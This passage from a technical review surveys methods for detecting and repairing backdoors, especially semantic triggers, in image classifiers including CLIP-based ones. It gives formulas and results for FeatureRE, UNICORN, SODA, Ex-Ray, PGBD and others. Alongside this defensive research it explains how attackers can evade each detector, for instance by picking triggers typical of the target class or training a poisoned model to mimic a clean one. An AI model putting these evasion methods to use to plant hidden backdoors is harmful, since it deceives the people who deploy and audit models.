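However, the defender has to tell the editor what to change. In the attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the prompt names both the trigger, such as "red flower", and the general kind of object in the photograph, such as "dog". Unlike the attacker, the defender doesn't know which trigger to name.

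Naming the object in the prompt can also be a problem. For a classifier of dog breeds, the prompt only needs to say "dog", and the suspect classifier still has to identify the breed. In the running example, the prompt would have to contain "car", which is the label the classifier is supposed to predict. A defender with another model that reliably recognises cars could use that model instead of the suspect classifier.

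A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try a list of edits, such as repainting the object, removing accessories, replacing the background, evening out the lighting and relaxing the facial expression. Sun and colleagues planted 14 semantic backdoors, with triggers that include paint, a striped wall, poor light and the pattern on a T-shirt, so the list would have to be long. Applying every edit to every image would also remove information that the classifier needs. Even when the trigger was known, the editing model that Wang, Chen and colleagues used sometimes failed, for instance when they asked it to put a collar on a car.

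Editing one attribute at a time and watching the label seems more promising. If painting the car red changes the label from "frog" to "car", the defender has found both the trigger and the true class. This would need one edit and one classification for each attribute on the list, and would miss any attribute the defender hadn't thought to include.

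## Trigger inversion in feature space

Neural Cleanse misses the green-car trigger partly because two green cars share few pixel values. Their activations inside the network should be more alike, because a classifier that labels green cars as frogs must compute something that distinguishes them from other cars. Several later methods therefore search for triggers in these activations, where a trigger may be consistent even if its pixels vary.

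### Constant features instead of constant pixels

Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the Neural Cleanse author) believed their method, FeatureRE, was the first to detect backdoors this way. The defender splits the classifier in two, by default after the last convolutional layer. The first part, $\mathcal{A}$, turns an image $x$ into activations $a = \mathcal{A}(x)$, and the second, $\mathcal{B}$, turns those activations into a label.

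The method builds on an observation about how backdoors behave. A white square produces the label "frog" whatever else the picture shows, so the activations that respond to the square must settle the label regardless of the others. Wang and colleagues call the trigger's activations "orthogonal" to the rest. Suppose a mask $m$ selects these activations and $t$ holds the values they take when the trigger is present. Triggered images then lie on or near the hyperplane

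$$H = \{\,a : m \odot a = m \odot t\,\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In other words, triggered images agree on the selected activations and can differ on all the others.

The researchers checked this on six CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different kind of backdoor. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, to pick the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Those neurons had similar values for most triggered images but not for clean ones.

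A defender has no triggered images, so FeatureRE has to create some. It trains a network $F$ that takes an image and returns an altered one, and searches for $F$ and $m$ together:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{B}((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\; y_t\big), \qquad t = \mathrm{mean}\big(m\odot \mathcal{A}(F(x))\big)$$

The formula resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, except that it blends activations instead of pixels. Each round of the search has four steps:

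1. $F$ alters some clean images of one class.
2. $\mathcal{A}$ computes the activations of the altered images, and their average on the masked positions becomes $t$.
3. The defender writes $t$ into the masked positions of the unaltered images' activations and leaves the other positions alone.
4. $\mathcal{B}$ computes the labels, and the optimiser adjusts $F$ and then $m$ so that more of them equal $y_t$.

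Without limits, $F$ could turn every photograph into a frog, so the search has three bounds. The mean squared difference between an image and its altered version must stay below 0.15. The masked activations must have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across altered images, which is the feature-space counterpart of requiring a fixed pattern. The mask can cover at most 5% of the activations, because overwriting all of them with a frog's would also produce the label "frog".

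If the search reaches the target label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. It doesn't compare classes, so it needs no anomaly index. Because $F$ is a network that takes each image as input, it could in principle paint a car's doors green and leave the road grey, which a fixed mask and pattern can't do.

### Results on filters and warps

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, using ten clean images per class. It classified 93% of the models correctly on average. On CIFAR-10 models with a colour filter as the trigger, it also scored 93%, compared with 83% for ABS and 50% for K-Arm. K-Arm scored 50% because it classified all 40 models as clean, and half of them were. With ordinary patch triggers, K-Arm classified every model correctly and FeatureRE misclassified one.

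When an attacker trained the models to evade FeatureRE, detection accuracy dropped to 65%. This training also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images to 87%, compared with 94% for models with an ordinary patch backdoor.

The results on filters and warps are weak evidence about semantic triggers such as green cars, because filters and warps can be applied to any image and $F$ only has to approximate them. Reese and colleagues credit feature-space methods with detecting "complex or semantically rich triggers", but the triggers in the FeatureRE experiments were patches, filters, warps and other patterns that an attacker adds to an existing image.

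### The green car and the three bounds

Sun and colleagues suggest that in the green-car model, neurons that respond to "green" and neurons that respond to "wheels" jointly contribute to the label "frog". If so, the effect of the trigger's activations depends on the other activations. Writing the "green" values into a ship's activations represents a green ship, which the network should still classify as a ship.

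FeatureRE partly avoids this problem because it searches each pair of source and target classes separately. In the search from car to frog, all the activations come from cars, so the "wheels" part is already present. Wang and colleagues didn't test a backdoor that works on only one class. Their closest experiment used a trigger that shifts every class to the next one on the list, and FeatureRE classified 18 of 20 models correctly. The objection that a backdoor may work on only one class is therefore weaker against FeatureRE than against Neural Cleanse, although the experiments don't rule it out.

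The limit on image change looks like a bigger obstacle. Repainting the red door from the earlier example lowers its red value by 170 and raises its green value by 130. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared change over the three colour values is about 0.23. If the paint covers 40% of the picture, the change to the whole image is 0.09, which is within the limit of 0.15. For a white car, the same calculation gives 0.17, which is over the limit.

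But Wang and colleagues measure the change on preprocessed images. Preprocessing commonly divides each colour value by its standard deviation over the dataset, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Repainting the red car would then count as a change of about 1.5, ten times the limit. $F$ could add only a faint green tint, which may or may not be enough to activate the backdoor.

A defender can loosen the bounds, but this causes more false alarms. Raising the limit on image change from 0.15 to 0.35 increased the number of clean models that FeatureRE flagged from 1 to 3 out of 20. Doubling the mask size increased it from 1 to 2. These numbers are small, but even 0.35 is far below 1.5, and a much looser bound would let $F$ produce images of frogs.

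The mask may also be harder to find when the trigger is a feature the classifier already uses. A white square doesn't help a clean classifier recognise anything, so a backdoored network can give it activations of its own. But a clean classifier already uses green to recognise frogs and the leaves they sit on. If the backdoor uses the same activations, a search for a small, separate group may find nothing to isolate, or it may find the ordinary difference between cars and frogs, which exists in clean models too.

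### Learning where the trigger is simple

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, went back to a mask and a pattern but dropped the premise that these have to describe pixels. (All four of them had also worked on FeatureRE.) They define a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts an image into some other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. For a white square, $\phi$ can leave the image as it is. A filter changes every pixel, but it would be a small, fixed change in a representation that stored the picture's overall tint as a separate number. Green paint would be one too, if a representation stored the colour of the car separately from everything else.

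The defender doesn't know which representation to use, so UNICORN learns it, with one network for $\phi$ and another for $\phi^{-1}$. The second network must nearly undo the first, and the mask can cover at most 10% of the new representation. The triggered image must also score at least 0.85 against the original on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1.

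The green paint would also narrowly fail the SSIM test, though a slightly weaker tint would pass. One factor in SSIM compares the average brightness $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of two image regions using the ratio $2\mu_1\mu_2/(\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2)$. For the red door, this ratio is 0.29 in the red channel, 0.36 in the green and 1 in the blue, or 0.55 on average. If the other factors stay at 1 and the paint again covers 40% of the picture, the image scores about 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the white car.

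UNICORN excludes green cars mainly through a requirement on the network's activations. It takes the activations that respond to the recovered trigger, combines them with the remaining activations of a different, randomly chosen image, and checks that the network still predicts the target label. Because UNICORN runs one search per target label rather than one per pair of source and target labels, the other image can show anything. A car's "green" activations would be combined with those of a ship or a dog, and the network wouldn't predict the target label.

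A defender can't just drop this requirement. In a test on one architecture, the recovered triggers worked on 94% of images when the search included it and 65% when it didn't. A defender might be able to keep the requirement and draw the other images only from cars, but would then need to run a separate search for every pair of classes.

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on eight kinds of trigger, including patches, filters, warps and a reduction in the number of colours. The changes it found produced the target label 95.6% of the time on average. In a direct comparison on warps, UNICORN's success rate was almost 100% and Neural Cleanse's was 62%. These rates don't measure whether UNICORN can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

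### Starting from the clean features

FeatureRE and UNICORN both need some description of how a trigger appears in activations or in a learned representation. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender who has never seen a trigger will often describe it badly. The defender has clean images, so the paper's method, BTI-DBF, identifies the features of those images and treats the remaining features as suspicious.

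It starts by looking for a mask $m$ over the activations such that the network classifies clean images correctly from the masked activations and wrongly from the others:

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{A}(x)\odot m),\,y\big) \;-\; \ell\big(\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{A}(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

It then trains a generator that alters images so that the masked activations stay the same and the others change as much as possible, while limiting how much the pixels change. Finally, the defender runs the altered images through the classifier and takes the most frequent label as the target class. The method needs one search for the whole model instead of one per class, and took about a minute in the researchers' tests.

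The table shows how often five methods identified the right target class on CIFAR-10. Each rate comes from 50 trials (ten models, five runs each), and random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint picture laid over the image | 100% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
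| Warp | 16% | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Pattern computed separately for each image | 18% | 16% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Fewer colours | 16% | 22% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE does little better than guessing on warps here, although it classified 93% of models correctly in its developers' own test on the same dataset. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a method can correctly flag a model and still name the wrong class. Even so, the gap suggests that feature-space results depend heavily on the setup. Xu and colleagues included their own method, BTI-DBF, in this comparison, so its near-perfect results also warrant caution.

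BTI-DBF seems poorly suited to green cars. The network needs the activations for wheels to recognise cars and those for green to recognise frogs, so the search should mark both groups as benign. The generator must then leave both groups unchanged, so it can make almost any change except making a car look green. The method could still succeed if the network has separate neurons that respond only to the combination of green and car. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it relies to some extent on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean images form distinct groups in feature space. It withstood one attack designed to blur that distinction, but its trigger was a faint overlay.

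Later researchers found weaknesses on artificial triggers as well. *BAN* (2024) points out that the formula does not limit the size of the mask. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by marking more activations as benign, until the mask is all ones and no suspicious activations remain. A constrained version of this step fixed the problem in *BAN*'s tests.

*REFINE* (2025) examines the triggers that BTI-DBF recovers. The recovered trigger was close to the original when the original was a patch, but clearly different when it was a picture laid faintly over the whole image. In the second case, a purifier trained to remove the recovered trigger did a poor job on the real one. Yet BTI-DBF had named the right target class for this kind of trigger in all 50 of Xu and colleagues' trials. A substitute trigger can therefore reveal a backdoor but be of little use for removing the real trigger from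 images. For semantic triggers, this would limit what a defender gains from a successful search, because a defender who learns that a model has a backdoor towards "frog" still wouldn't know to look for green cars.

### Comparing the trigger with natural differences

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives many counterexamples to the premise that clean classes need clearly larger patterns than the target class. In one clean ImageNet classifier, a 25×25 patch with the eyes and beak of a junco made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. Planted triggers can also be large. In round 2 of the TrojAI competition, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When the researchers allowed ABS to search for patterns as large as the largest polygons, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

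Ex-Ray therefore ignores size and asks what a recovered trigger is made of. It takes a trigger that another method, such as ABS, has found between a victim class $V$ and a target class $T$. It then looks for the smallest set of neurons, described by a mask $M$, that accounts for the natural difference between the two classes. With $a_V$ and $a_T$ for the activations of images from each class, two conditions must hold:

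$$\mathcal{B}\big((1-M)\odot a_V + M\odot a_T\big) = T, \qquad \mathcal{B}\big((1-M)\odot a_T + M\odot a_V\big) = V$$

Copying the masked activations from $T$ images to $V$ images must change the predicted label to $T$, and copying them in the other direction must change it to $V$. Ex-Ray computes a second mask in the same way for the difference between $V$ images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two masks overlap substantially, the trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural.

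For example, in the clean TrojAI model where ABS had wrongly flagged the symbol on a traffic sign as a trigger, the two masks had much in common, so Ex-Ray rejected the detection. In a backdoored model whose trigger was a purple polygon, the masks had little in common, so Ex-Ray kept the detection.

On thousands of TrojAI models, Ex-Ray removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms. It also wrongly dismissed some planted triggers, which increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Liu and colleagues report that it helped detect several attacks they call semantic, such as the composite attack, but the attacker still edits the training images in those attacks.

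In a test that involved no editing, Sun and colleagues ran Ex-Ray on their 14 models with semantic backdoors and 7 clean ones. Ex-Ray gave 9 of the backdoored models a probability above 0.6 of containing a backdoor. The other 5 scored below 0.5, as did all 7 clean models. If the scores were unrelated to the backdoors, all nine high scores would belong to backdoored models less than 1% of the time.

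This is much better than Neural Cleanse and K-Arm did on the same models, and it is evidence that inversion can work on semantic triggers. K-Arm's false alarms on those models came from pairs of similar classes, and Ex-Ray is designed to dismiss such alarms.

A high probability doesn't prove that Ex-Ray found the actual trigger. Its result depends on the pattern that the other method supplies, and that pattern could be a substitute that looks nothing like green paint. If the other method returns only an ordinary frog-like pattern, Ex-Ray will correctly reject it and classify the model as clean.

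Ex-Ray is also likely to classify some semantic triggers as natural features even when the search finds them. Many frogs are green, so "green" may be one of the features that distinguish frogs from cars. A trigger made of green paint would then overlap with the natural difference between the classes. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger typical of the target class. A striped wall should be easier to recognise as foreign, because stripes have little to do with the difference between a car and a truck.

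### Pictures for people to interpret

The methods so far all compare a number with a threshold. Feature synthesis instead relies on a person to separate planted features from natural ones. It generates images, or parts of images, that strongly push the classifier towards one label, and the person looks at them. If the images for "frog" keep showing shiny green metal and wheels, the person may guess the trigger even though it is neither small nor constant.

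Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, using three types of trigger: patches, image styles and natural features. For the natural-feature triggers, they relabelled unedited photographs that already contained a certain object, such as a fork, so this type fits the strict definition of a semantic trigger. They then showed people the output of various synthesis methods and asked them to pick the trigger from a list of options.

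The researchers also used the benchmark to test 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the label, as Februus does with its heat map. These methods often failed to highlight the trigger even when given images that contained it. Synthesis doesn't need such images, which a defender who has only the finished model wouldn't have.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up competition in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The entries set a new record on the benchmark, but the organisers concluded that helping people identify backdoors reliably was still hard.

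The tests were also easier than a real inspection. People chose from a list that included the right answer, but a defender has to think of "fork" unprompted. A defender who doesn't know the target class would also have to look at pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, most of which have natural features that look odd in isolation. Poor lighting or a dark background, which Sun and colleagues used in several of their models, would be much harder to spot in a synthetic picture than a fork, which has a recognisable outline.

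### A return to small perturbations

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest inversion methods, returns to reconstructing triggers in pixel space. It examines classifiers built on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space and labels an image by finding the class description closest to it. Companies often pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes. In the kind of adaptation the paper studies, the image and text networks stay frozen. The provider trains only a small additional network that adjusts the class descriptions to each image, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network.

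Methods such as FeatureRE look for unusual image features, but the backdoor barely changes the image's representation. It mainly changes the text side. CLIP-Inspector therefore judges the model by its output. For each class $c$, it searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that it adds to every image in a set of about 1,000 unlabelled photographs of other things. With $l_k$ for the model's score for class $k$, the search maximises the average of

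$$l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c}\, l_k(x+\delta)$$

which is the lead of class $c$ over its strongest rival. No colour value can change by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale, so the perturbation is practically invisible.

CLIP-Inspector then combines how often each perturbation works on other photographs and how low the loss went into a score. It reports a backdoor if any class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average. Like Neural Cleanse, it relies on the idea that the target class should be unusually easy to reach, but it compares success at a fixed perturbation size rather than the perturbation size needed for a fixed success rate.

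CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. Since 40 of them had backdoors, a method that flagged every model would have got 40 right, so the area under the ROC curve is more informative. It was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for the optimiser from Tao and colleagues, and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing.

Jindal and colleagues say that they haven't verified the method on semantic triggers and that nobody has yet demonstrated such attacks on CLIP models. The method's assumptions fit a green-car trigger even less well than FeatureRE's do. It applies the same perturbation to every image, and turning the red door green means changing the red value by 170, more than forty times the limit.

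CLIP-Inspector would have to find a substitute for the trigger, and there is some evidence that it can. No fixed perturbation can reproduce a warp, yet CLIP-Inspector identified the target class in 8 of 10 models with a warp trigger, compared with 2 of 10 for the optimiser from Tao and colleagues. But those backdoors worked on any image, including images of things outside the classifier's list of classes. The photographs that CLIP-Inspector searches with must not show any of the classes it is testing. If "car" is one of those classes, the set contains no cars, so a backdoor that works only on cars would not work on any of the photographs.

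## Detectors built for semantic backdoors

The methods in the previous section all look for an input that activates the backdoor. SODA, which detected all 14 backdoors planted by Sun and colleagues, instead measures how much each neuron contributes to each label, then looks for a label whose pattern of contributions is an outlier. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean images, none of which has to show the trigger.

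### Changing one neuron at a time

A classifier gives every class a raw score and returns the class with the highest one. SODA examines the last dense layer, whose neurons are closest to these scores, in four steps:

1. Run clean images of one class through the network and average the score of every class.
2. Add 1 to the activation of a single neuron, leave the others alone and average the scores again.
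3. Record how far each class's average score moved, ignoring the sign.
4. Repeat this for every neuron and for images of every class.

With $s_c$ for the score of class $c$ and $a_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$, the recorded effect is

$$e_{n,c} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[s_c] - \mathbb{E}[s_c \mid a_n \leftarrow a_n + 1]\,\Big|$$

The defender has no images of green cars, so a neuron that responds to the trigger may have zero activation on every available image. An older technique, leave-one-out, switches neurons off, which has no effect on a neuron already at zero. Adding 1 to the neuron's activation does show its effect. Leave-one-out identified the correct victim and target pair in only three of the 14 backdoored models, and it flagged one of the seven clean models.

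Sun and colleagues checked SODA's measurement against triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have. They listed the neurons that stand out on triggered images but not on clean ones. Using clean images alone, the measurement picked out 90.3% of these neurons on average. It also picked out 26.7% of the neurons that stand out only on clean images. Conventional influence estimation picked out 63.2% and 76.4%, respectively.

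In many networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so adding 1 to a neuron's activation changes the score by that neuron's weight, regardless of the image. For such a network, SODA is in effect comparing the output weights of the classes, which would explain why it can work without the trigger.

### Finding the target and the victim

SODA now has a list of effects for each class, with one entry per neuron. It compares each list $u$ with the average list $v$ of all the other classes, using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

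$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(u,v)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion, and near 0 if they are unrelated. SODA reports a class with an unusually low coefficient as the target, because that class depends on the neurons in an unusual way.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the digit classifier that labels an 8 on a blue background as a 3. In ascending order, starting with the digit 3, the correlations for the ten digits are

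**0.45**, 0.60, 0.64, 0.66, 0.67, 0.69, 0.69, 0.71, 0.72, 0.74.

Their median is 0.68. The distances from it have a median of 0.035, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 0.052. The digit 3 lies 0.23 below the median, so its anomaly index is about 4.4. The next lowest is the digit 8, with an index of about 1.5. (The paper describes the MAD as the mean of the distances, not their median. That version gives the digit 3 an index of 2.9, so the verdict is the same.)

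To find the victim class, SODA runs clean images of each remaining class through the model and looks at the target's score. The backdoor partly responds to the shape of the 8, so even an 8 on another background should raise the score for 3. In the example, the average score for 3 is 1.67 on images of 8s, 1.08 on images of 5s and lower on all other digits, which is a much thinner margin. By the same formula, the 8 has an index of only 1.6, below the usual cut-off, though leaving out the constant 1.4826 raises it to 2.4.

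Two classes that look alike can also raise each other's scores, so SODA discards a pair if the effect occurs in both directions. K-Arm similarly compares its forward and reverse masks.

With this procedure, SODA identified the correct victim and target in all 14 backdoored models and flagged none of the seven clean ones, taking less than three minutes per model. It also flagged none of four more clean digit classifiers, three of them trained on far fewer images of one digit than of the others. Eleven clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all eleven about 9% of the time.

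Detection depends on the layer analyzed. On the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, analyzing a middle layer revealed the green-car backdoor but not the striped-wall backdoor. Analyzing a layer near the input revealed neither and took almost ten hours.

### An attacker who knows about SODA

SODA does not assume that the trigger is small or has a fixed pattern. It does keep a version of Neural Cleanse's assumption that the target class stands out from the others, which requires most classes to be clean and fairly similar.

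Sun and colleagues tested SODA against an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty that makes the last layer respond more uniformly to different images. SODA still found the backdoor until the penalty made up 80% of the training objective. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 21%, too low for it to be useful.

This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the penalty evens out the activations across images, whereas SODA measures the neurons' effects on the scores. An attacker who targeted those effects directly might do better. Planting a backdoor in every class may also evade SODA, since no class would then be an outlier.

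### Repairing the model

Once SODA has named the victim and the target, it tries to remove the backdoor. It starts from a clean image of the victim class, such as a red car, and adjusts the pixels to increase

$$s_t(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

where $s_t$ is the score of the target class and the second term discourages extreme pixel values. Unlike in Neural Cleanse, each image gets its own changes. SODA makes up to 100 such images and gives them back their true label, "car". It then retrains the network on them together with clean images amounting to 5% of the training set, adjusting only the weights on paths through the suspicious neurons.

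The success rate fell to 0% on all 14 models, and accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on average and 4.9 at most. Some of these success rates were measured on very few photographs. For the green cars, the reported rates change in steps of a seventh, which suggests seven test images. A backdoor that still worked on 30% of such images would have about an 8% chance of failing on all seven.

The researchers also tried four existing repair methods:

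- NAD retrains a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the suspect model to imitate the copy's internal activity.
- ANP switches off neurons that react strongly to small disturbances.
- MOTH retrains the model so that moving an image from one class to another takes a larger change.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, to stop it from relying on features that merely happen to accompany a label.

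The averages below come from the results for the individual models. Before repair, the average success rate was 97.2%.

| Method | Average attack success after repair | Models below 15% | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0% | 14 of 14 | 2.0 |
| NAD | 34% | 5 of 14 | 2.6 |
| ANP | 52% | 5 of 14 | 1.9 |
| DFR | 68% | 4 of 14 | 2.3 |
| MOTH | 92% | 1 of 14 | 11.1 |

None of the four reliably removes these backdoors, but their results vary by network. ANP reduced the green-car backdoor to 14% in the smaller network but only to 71% in the larger one. NAD worked better in the larger network, reducing the backdoor to 29%, compared with 71% in the smaller one. A defender without images of green cars couldn't tell how well a repair had worked.

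The comparison favours SODA in one respect, because its repair uses the identities of the two classes involved and the other methods aren't given them. Retraining on altered cars labelled "car" might help NAD or ANP as well.

### Repair for worn objects

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) calls its method, PGBD, the first successful defence against semantic triggers, although SODA appeared the year before. PGBD only repairs models. Its basic version needs to know the target class, which the researchers suggest finding with Neural Cleanse.

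PGBD represents each class by a prototype, which is an average of the class's activations. If $P_c$ is the prototype for cars and $P_t$ the one for frogs, the vector $V_c = P_t - P_c$ points from cars to frogs in feature space. The defender retrains the model on clean images with an extra penalty:

$$L_s = \frac{\nabla L_p \cdot V_c}{\lVert \nabla L_p\rVert\,\lVert V_c\rVert}, \qquad L_p = \lVert \varphi(x) - P_c\rVert^2$$

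Here $\varphi(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$. The gradient of $L_p$ with respect to the activations points from the prototype to the image. The penalty is therefore high when a car's activations are shifted away from those of other cars and toward those of frogs. PGBD can be used without identifying the cause of this shift, which makes it better suited to a trigger without a fixed form than methods that begin by reconstructing the trigger.

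Amula and colleagues tested PGBD on photographs of celebrities, with ten people for each trigger. The sunglasses were real, but the tattoo and the masks came from Snapchat filters. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean faces, then the attack success rate.

| Method | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93%, 86% | 78%, 72% | 69%, 100% |
| Plain retraining on clean images | 98%, 74% | 92%, 32% | 73%, 21% |
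| NAD | 70%, 40% | 85%, 18% | 28%, 0% |
| I-BAU | 91%, 83% | 83%, 24% | 73%, 59% |
| FT-SAM | 89%, 26% | 92%, 9% | 76%, 48% |
| MCL | 33%, 38% | 40%, 2% | 21%, 10% |
| PGBD | 72%, 5% | 87%, 2% | 63%, 3% |
| PGBD, target unknown | 63%, 2% | 74%, 4% | 54%, 0% |

(I-BAU, FT-SAM and MCL are other retraining methods. MCL relies on a trigger that the defender has reconstructed by inversion.)

PGBD is the only method that reduces the attack success of all three backdoors to 5% or less while keeping the model usable. On sunglasses, the only unedited trigger, the model's accuracy falls by 22 points. Amula and colleagues rank the methods by a measure that gives equal weight to the share of accuracy kept and the share of attack success removed, and PGBD narrowly beats FT-SAM on sunglasses, with 0.86 against 0.83. But the model is only 72% accurate after PGBD, compared with 89% after FT-SAM, so a company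 that uses it to unlock doors for staff might prefer FT-SAM. Amula and colleagues also adjusted PGBD's settings for each trigger, while they ran most of the competing methods with default settings.

Relying on Neural Cleanse is a more serious weakness. When Wenger and colleagues tested it on backdoored models whose trigger was a real pair of sunglasses, it flagged only one in ten. The version in the last row avoids Neural Cleanse by treating every class as the target in turn, but it loses 30 points of accuracy on the sunglasses model.

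In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues list a related approach for models like CLIP. The defender fine-tunes the model on plausible counterfactuals, which are examples altered to try to break the link between an attribute and the target label. They report strong robustness against semantic triggers, but they define these broadly, including accessories and colour shifts.

### Comparing a model with trained references

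Berta and colleagues detect backdoors by comparing the suspect model with models whose history the defender knows. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains classifiers. The authority supplies the data and specifies the training procedure, so it knows what a clean model should look like. It can't just retrain the model and check for an identical result, because training involves randomness that the company can't fully reproduce.

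The authority first trains 14 clean models, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the images. It also trains 14 poisoned ones, each with a backdoor of the authority's own choosing. The company's backdoor can be different. To compare two models on an image, the authority takes their lists of class scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes

$$1 - \frac{\langle z_1, z_2\rangle}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

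which is 0 if the scores are in the same proportions. It does this for a whole set of images and takes the standard deviation of the results as the distance between the models. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and the authority reports a backdoor if the score exceeds a threshold.

The authority chooses the threshold that gives the highest value of Youden's J on its own models:

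$$J = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1$$

If a detector catches 12 of 14 poisoned models and passes 13 of 14 clean ones, J is 0.86 + 0.93 − 1, or 0.79. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random or flags every model scores about 0. With 28 models, a J of 0.36 means that 19 were classified correctly, and random guessing would get at least that many right 4.4% of the time.

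The images used for the comparison can be ordinary test images, or test images that the authority has altered to make the models err. They can also be "inverted" images, which the authority generates from the suspect model to resemble possible triggers. For each class $y$, it starts from the activations $h$ of a real training image and looks for activations $\hat h$ that minimise

$$\gamma\,\frac{\langle h,\hat h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\hat h\rVert} - p_y(\hat h)$$

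where $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$ and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The result should be as unlike the real example as possible but still get its label. A generator network then produces an image with roughly those activations. In a model with fruit and vegetables hidden in the "horse" class, the pictures generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

### Scores against other detectors

To poison a CIFAR-10 model, Berta and colleagues chose one class at random and added to it all the images of an unrelated category from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, they added images of another ImageNet class.

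Some models had standard training and others had adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the most misleading version within a small distance of it. In the table, "±4" and "±8" are the most a colour value could change on the 0–255 scale. The entries are values of Youden's J.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, standard | ±4 | ±8 | Imagenette, standard | ±4 | ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
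| References, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| References, altered test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| References, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SCALE-UP, inverted images | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SCALE-UP, test images | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
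| SCALE-UP, training images | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray, test images | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray, training images | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

The researchers used ModelDiff, another measure of the distance between models, in their own procedure. DFTND, which compares the perturbation that misleads a model on one image with one that misleads it on many, classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean.

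The methods in the top four rows had far more information than the rest, since they use the clean training data and 28 reference models, while K-Arm uses a single finished model. Berta and colleagues also chose their distance measure after trying many combinations on four of these six sets of models, so the scores in the table are probably a little optimistic. SCALE-UP was at a disadvantage because it normally tests individual images, and here it had to test whole models without any backdoor images.

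The procedure also worked on other network designs, scoring 0.86 to 1.00 on test images. It did less well on a face recogniser for 100 people, where training images gave the best score, 0.71, and inverted images scored only 0.07. The authority can find out in advance which images work by testing them on its own models.

A dishonest company that knows the detection method can train a clean model, then train the poisoned one to imitate the clean model's scores on clean images. The researchers included 15 such models in a test of 25 poisoned and 25 clean Imagenette models. Using inverted images, the method scored 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180, compared with 0.39 and 0.48 using ordinary test images. K-Arm and Ex-Ray scored between −0.04 and 0.08. ULP, a classifier trained to recognise poisoned models, scored 0.28.

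All this takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the test task stays secret. The method is no use to someone who buys a finished model trained on private data. It is also unsuited to the usual green-car attack, because the mislabelled cars are already in the developer's own dataset and there is no clean version to train reference models on.

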